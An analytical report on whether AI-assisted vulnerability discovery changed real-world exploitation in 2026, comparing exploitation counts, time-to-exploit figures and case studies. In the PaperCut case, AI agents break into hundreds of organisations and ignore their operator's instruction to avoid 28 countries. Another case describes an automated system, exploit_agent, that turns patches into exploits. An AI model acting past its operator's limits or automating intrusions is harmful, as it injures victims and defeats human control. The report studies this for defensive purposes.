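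In a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7 percent did not fully remove the vulnerability. An attacker who reads such a patch may learn about a flaw that can still be exploited on updated machines.

Developers can avoid revealing flaws one by one if they remove whole classes of them or delete code that outsiders can reach. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 percent in 2025, as Google's developers wrote more of the new code in languages that prevent such mistakes. Researchers at another company used a language model to help remove a fifth of the code that an attacker could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. Such changes take longer than a patch, but they also reduce the supply of future flaws.

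### Flaws that never reach the records

The surge in CVE records shows that defenders found more flaws, but not how many of those flaws attackers already held in secret. If attackers held 1,000 secret flaws at the start of the year, the 89,749 new records might include 900 of them or only nine.

Most of attackers' exploits may also be for products other than those with the most new records. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft issued two-thirds of the additional CVE records. Maintainers and outsiders can search open-source code for flaws, and large vendors can search their own code. A small maker of VPN gateways may not search its code, and outsiders usually cannot read it. Repairs could therefore reduce the supply of flaws in browsers and operating systems while leaving attackers plenty in network appliances.

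Repair records also don't show who found a flaw first. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did. The first known attempts to exploit them came more than two months after Calif's report, which is consistent with that statement. But an attacker who had used the flaws sparingly for years might have left no evidence that anyone recognised, and the patch would have ended those attacks without anyone learning of them.

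The most direct test would be to repeat RAND's study with a current collection of exploits. A government or an exploit company could check what share of its secret flaws other people published in 2026 and compare it with earlier years. If 5 or 6 percent became public, AI would have changed little for that holder, despite the surge in records. If half did, the holder would need to replace most of its reserve every two years.

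## Attacks recorded in 2026

If the difficulty of building exploits had kept the yearly zero-day count within its range, the count should have started to rise above that range in 2026, once AI models had made exploits easy to build. Several organisations have published partial-year counts of real attacks. Google's count shows a modest rise in zero-days and a clearer rise in attacks on flaws that vendors had already disclosed.

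### Google's count to August

Google's figures are the easiest to compare with the earlier range. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. The table combines figures reported by Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, and Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. The n-day figures are the totals minus the zero-days.

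| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| All exploited flaws, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days, per month | about 8 | about 11 |
| N-days, per month | about 2.6 | about 6.6 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |

Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. Greig quotes its researchers as saying that rapid weaponisation of high-risk flaws drove the increase, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". On these figures, attackers exploited about seven more flaws a month than in 2025, about four of them n-days and three zero-days, so n-days account for only a narrow majority of the increase. If Google's yearly count of 90 zero-days, or 7.5 a month, is used for 2025 instead, the increase divides about evenly. But the monthly number of n-days more than doubled, while that of zero-days rose by roughly 40 percent.

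All of the growth was in flaws that Google rates high risk. Attackers exploited other flaws at the same rate in both periods, 8.25 a month, with 99 in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Greig that a high-risk flaw lets attackers directly harm a system's security without overcoming a major obstacle, and that exploits for such flaws tend to be reliable and usable on a wide scale. Attackers who used AI to build exploits in bulk would probably start with these flaws. But the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled between January and August, so attackers also had more to choose from.

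By the end of August, attackers had exploited 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. That share will rise, because attackers had only a few weeks to use the newest flaws.

### Could chance explain the rise?

At 11 a month, a full year would bring 132 zero-days, well above the band of 60 to 100. That is just inside the range of 26 to 140 predicted for one more year from the yearly counts since 2022. If the underlying rate had not changed, a yearly total that far from the average would occur about 7 percent of the time.

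Comparing 2026 with 2025 alone gives a weaker result. The usual test divides the difference between two monthly rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

**z = (new rate − old rate) ÷ √(combined rate × (1/8 + 1/12))**

The 8 and 12 are the number of months in each period. Eleven zero-days a month for eight months makes 88, and eight a month for twelve months makes 96, for a total of 184 in 20 months, or 9.2 a month. The typical chance difference between the two monthly rates is 1.38. The observed difference is 3, so z is about 2.2. If zero-days turned up independently at a constant rate, a difference this large would occur about 3 percent of the time.

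But zero-days don't turn up independently, and the variance of the yearly counts since 2022 is about three times what this test assumes. Allowing for that makes the typical difference due to chance about 1.75 times as large and lowers z to 1.2. Chance would produce a difference this large more than one time in five.

The result also depends on which months Google's rounded average of 11 a month covers. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) gives it as the rate for the months before August, when Google counted 22. The eight-month total would then be 99. Markovic gives it as the average for all eight months, in which case the seven months before August averaged about 9.4. The table repeats the test under both readings.

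| Zero-days in 2026 | Zero-days in 2025 | z, if independent | z, with the extra variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 in eight months | 96 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 88 in eight months | 90 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 99 in eight months | 96 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 99 in eight months | 90 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 66 in seven months (without August) | 96 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The corrected figure reaches 2 only under the most favourable assumptions. That is the usual threshold for treating a difference as more than chance. The correction is also uncertain, because it is based on just four yearly counts.

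Late discoveries will probably strengthen the case for a rise, because investigators have had most of a year to find missed attacks from 2025 but hardly any time to find those from the summer of 2026. Google added three zero-days to its counts for 2023 and 2024 after publishing them. Three more in 2026 would raise the corrected z only from 1.2 to 1.4, so revisions would have to be much larger than usual to settle whether there was a rise.

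August may have been the start of a new pace or just a busy month. If zero-days occurred independently at a constant average rate of 9.4 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 3,000 months, but exploit chains and campaigns make such months more common than that. The year will end at about 126 zero-days if the last four months of 2026 return to 9.4 a month, or about 176 if they match August. Ordinary variation would be very unlikely to produce the higher total.

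### Counts by other organisations

VulnCheck recorded no rise in early attacks in the first half of 2026. Garrity reports in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the company found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in those six months. For 23.43 percent of them, or about 116, attacks began on or before the day the CVE record was published. The 2025 figure was 256, an average of 128 per half-year. The drop is small enough to be chance.

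This conflicts with Google's result less than it seems to, because VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June and the one exceptional month in Google's series was August. Before August, Google's zero-day rate was probably only a little above its 2025 level.

VulnCheck's total rose from an average of 442 per half-year in 2025 to 495 in the first half of 2026, but all of the increase was in content management systems, the software that runs websites. These accounted for about 165 of the flaws, a third of the list and as many as in all of 2025. The number in all other products fell from about 360 per half-year to 330. Attackers may have turned to website software because exploits for it are easy to build, with or without AI. But the companies that monitor WordPress add-ons have also been reporting more of the attacks they see. One of them, Patchstack, was the first to report attacks on 70 of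 the 495 flaws.

A shortage of skilled labour should have limited attacks most in browsers, phones and operating systems, where exploits are hardest to build. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several known-exploited lists, shows no sign of a surge in these products. The lists added 674 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, of which 206 were in web publishing software and 114 in network appliances. Only 12 were in browsers and seven in mobile and consumer hardware. Operating systems averaged 7.3 a month, compared with 6.9 when the series began in 2021. These totals could miss a recent change because they mix zero-days with n-days and date each flaw from when a list added it, not from when attacks began.

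The security firm Rapid7 also sees little effect from AI on exploitation so far. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the firm tracked 43 newly exploited severe flaws in the third quarter. An attacker could use 34 of them without a login or any action by the victim. AI helped carry out the attack in only 8 percent of the threat reports Rapid7 followed, and people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, who heads the firm's intelligence work, said that AI had greatly increased the discovery of flaws but that a matching increase in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

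#### Flaws that AI found

Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. Over the same six months, the ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records was 1.4 percent. These similar rates give no sign that attackers prefer AI-found flaws, even though half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, so a moderate preference either way would not show up in these figures.

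Only a small share of the flaws AI has found are also open to attack. Anthropic announced 23,019 findings from its programme that gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Garrity could match 126 of them to published CVE records, and attackers had exploited one of those. For the rest, outsiders mostly have no patch or public description to work from.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

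If AI makes it easy to turn a patch into an exploit, attacks should follow patches sooner. Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and the first observed attack, and the organisations that measure it disagree about whether it has shortened. The Mandiant and CISA figures below, and those for public exploit code, come from Lbath and colleagues.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
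|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days (2018–2019) | −7 days (2025) |
| CISA's list | Median time from CVE record to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days (2022–2025) | 2 to 5 days (2026) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE record to evidence of attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Mean time from disclosure to attack, severe flaws only | | 3 days (third quarter of 2026) |
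| Public exploit code | Median time from CVE record to first exploit | 1 to 2 days (2020–2025) | 5 days (2026) |

Mandiant's figures suggest that the time from patch to attack has fallen sharply and CISA's suggest no change, but both could be right. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. Attacks on nine of them begin five days after their patches, and attacks on the tenth begin 115 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days and the median is 5 days. A few long-running zero-day attacks can therefore make the mean negative without changing the median.

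A negative time to exploit also has little to do with how fast attackers can work from a patch, because attackers who strike before a patch is released cannot study it. Mandiant's figure would fall if attackers used more zero-days, used them for longer before anyone noticed, or gave up on older n-days. Most of the fall came before language models were finding flaws in real software, as the mean was already down to 5 days in 2023.

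The CISA figures could fail to reflect a real change. A median of 2 to 5 days cannot fall much further, and part of it is the time CISA needs to confirm an attack. If attackers cut their preparation from three days to three hours, the listing dates might hardly change. CISA also listed 24 to 30 percent of each year's entries on or before the date of the CVE record, with no trend. On Zero Day Clock's combined lists, the share for the latest half-year is about 28 percent.

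VulnCheck's median fell by a third, even though the number of flaws with evidence of attacks within 31 days of publication barely changed. It was about 200 for flaws published in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The fall must therefore come mostly from flaws first attacked after more than 31 days. Attackers may have exploited some of these flaws sooner than before, or they may have started fewer attacks on very old flaws, which would lower the median even if no one worked faster.

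None of these measures isolates the time from a patch to the first attack by someone who learned of the flaw from that patch, which is the interval AI should shorten most. To measure it, investigators would have to exclude every flaw that attackers had already used as a zero-day.

### AI-built exploits in real attacks

Individual cases are better evidence of what attackers did with AI, but not of how often they did it. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

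#### BeyondTrust

In February 2026, attackers exploited a command-injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron AI had discovered the flaw without human direction. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

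Google presents the case as evidence that AI finds flaws attackers want. The case does not show that attackers used AI, and the reports contain no claim that they did. Command injection flaws are among the easiest to exploit, so six groups could well have built exploits by hand within a week. AI's contribution was to make the flaw public, which gave attackers an n-day and so did not add to the zero-day count.

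#### A zero-day that criminals planned to use widely

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers built with AI. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing servers. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many targets. Google alerted the vendor and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

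Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained tutorial-style explanations, a made-up severity score and unusually tidy, textbook code. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it helped find the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the script. If the criminals had deleted the explanations and the score, Google would have had much less evidence, so other AI-built exploits may have gone unrecognised.

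The flaw was a logic error. The developer had written in an exception that the program should not have trusted. Fuzzers would not detect such an error, but a language model can read the code and identify that the exception contradicts the purpose of the check. Once found, the flaw took little work to exploit, so AI probably reduced the work of finding it rather than of weaponising it.

The exploit also required a valid password. It would have made stolen logins more valuable, but the criminals would still have had to buy or steal them. If Google stopped the attack in time, the flaw would not count as a zero-day under Google's rules.

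#### The PaperCut campaign

In late August 2026, attackers combined two zero-day flaws to attack PaperCut, a program that manages printers in schools and offices. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Another campaign began four days after the disclosure, and its operator is also believed to have built the exploits with AI.

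*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, describes the second campaign from GreyNoise's investigation. A single operator directed a few hundred AI agents, which set up a test system, wrote the exploits and downloaded a list of targets. The agents broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting, and the next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

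The campaign doesn't add to the zero-day count, because the flaws were already n-days when the agents started work. One person with an ordinary budget was able to attack hundreds of organisations without a zero-day because so many of them hadn't installed a four-day-old update.

#### An agent that attacked without supervision

Google said in September 2026 that it had not seen attackers use a fully automatic system to find a flaw and break in, but in November it described one. Its researchers found the system, which they named exploit_agent, on a server that its owner had left exposed to the internet. According to Otto, the system monitored popular web software for patches, compared the code before and after each patch to identify what had been fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it. It used several language models, some from leading companies and some running on the attackers' own machines.

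The server also held data from victims, mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. Notes in Russian suggest that its operators spoke the language, but Google did not name a group or a state. The attackers had scripts for guessing passwords and for removing back doors left by rivals. Google did not say how many of the victims the agent broke into using exploits it wrote itself, so its success rate is unknown.

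Google says n-days were chosen because they limit the material an AI model has to examine. The material was also limited in the laboratory experiments that started from patches.

Riley reports that systems like this are easier to detect when they run without restraint, because they leave a trail. Detection matters little to someone who attacks many websites with flaws that are already public.

#### Exploits that do not work

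Much of what attackers and hobbyists have produced with AI is worthless. Hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP flaws appeared within days of the October patch, and Google found that most did not work and had probably been made with AI. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, about 40 percent more per month than in 2025. Fake AI-made exploits for well-known flaws were already common by then, and many of the files the team rejected contained no exploit code at all. The number of published exploits has therefore become a poor guide to how many are usable.

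State groups have been testing their exploits more carefully. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws (n-days) and check whether exploits for them worked.

### Why the rise was not larger

#### Too little time

The counts may be too early to show any effect from AI. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview, appeared only around August. VulnCheck's figures end before then, and Google's cover at most one month after the model's release.

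Suppose defenders normally catch eight zero-days a month, and the new models doubled attackers' use of them from the start of August. The expected count for January to August would be 72 instead of 64. With the usual extra variance, chance typically moves an eight-month count by about 14, so nobody could detect the increase. Attackers also need time to learn the tools, and investigators often take months to find an attack. The jump in August is consistent with an effect from the new models, but one month cannot confirm it.

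#### Little need for more zero-days

The cases of 2026 fit the view that many attackers didn't need more zero-days. Apart from the criminals' plan in May, the AI-built exploits targeted flaws that were already public, and the PaperCut operator found hundreds of victims that way. Google's n-day figures also rose more clearly than its zero-day figures. The test that gave 2.2 for zero-days gives about 4.3 for n-days, or 2.5 with the same allowance for extra variance.

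This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Google's zero-day count rose, though possibly by chance, and attackers who had no use for more zero-days would not have increased it. Second, VulnCheck, whose list is several times longer than Google's, found no increase in attacks within a month of disclosure. If AI had made attackers much more interested in recent n-days in general, those attacks should have increased in the first half of the year. The growth Google saw may be limited to high-risk flaws, or to July and August.

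#### Defenders got there first

Defenders may have found and fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Garrity expects that giving defenders early access to the strongest models will help them more than it helps attackers. VulnCheck recorded slightly fewer early attacks, which is consistent with that expectation.

There seems to have been little overlap between the flaws defenders found with AI and those attackers were using. At most 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws were known to be in use by attackers before disclosure, and in the BeyondTrust case the known attacks came after disclosure. Attackers may have been holding some of the other flaws in reserve, but outsiders can't check.

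Discovery by defenders could also have raised the count temporarily, if attackers rushed to use exploits they expected to lose. Such a rush would look like the jump in August and would end once the reserves ran low. To recognise it, investigators would need to know when attackers built the exploits, which public counts do not include.

#### Attacks that nobody saw

Poor detection certainly hides some of the attacks of 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes an example from November. After more than 100 CVE records appeared for OpenEMR, a free program that medical practices use to keep patient records, VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries. The first attacks came within a day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of them on CISA's list. Without the decoys, those attacks might not have appeared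 in any count.

Decoys detect some kinds of attack far better than others. The internet-facing decoys that Zero Day Clock relies on have recorded attacks on 45 percent of the known-exploited flaws in network devices but only 2 percent of those in operating systems, and they have never recorded an attack on an Apple product. They catch attackers who scan the internet, so they miss phone exploits sent to one chosen person.

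The counts are better evidence about some attackers than about others. If inexperienced criminals had begun using zero-days in large numbers, they would have hit many targets, left obvious traces and probably shown up in the figures by now. A spyware company or intelligence service could have used AI to double its supply of phone exploits in 2026 without changing any of these counts, if it used each exploit on only a handful of people.
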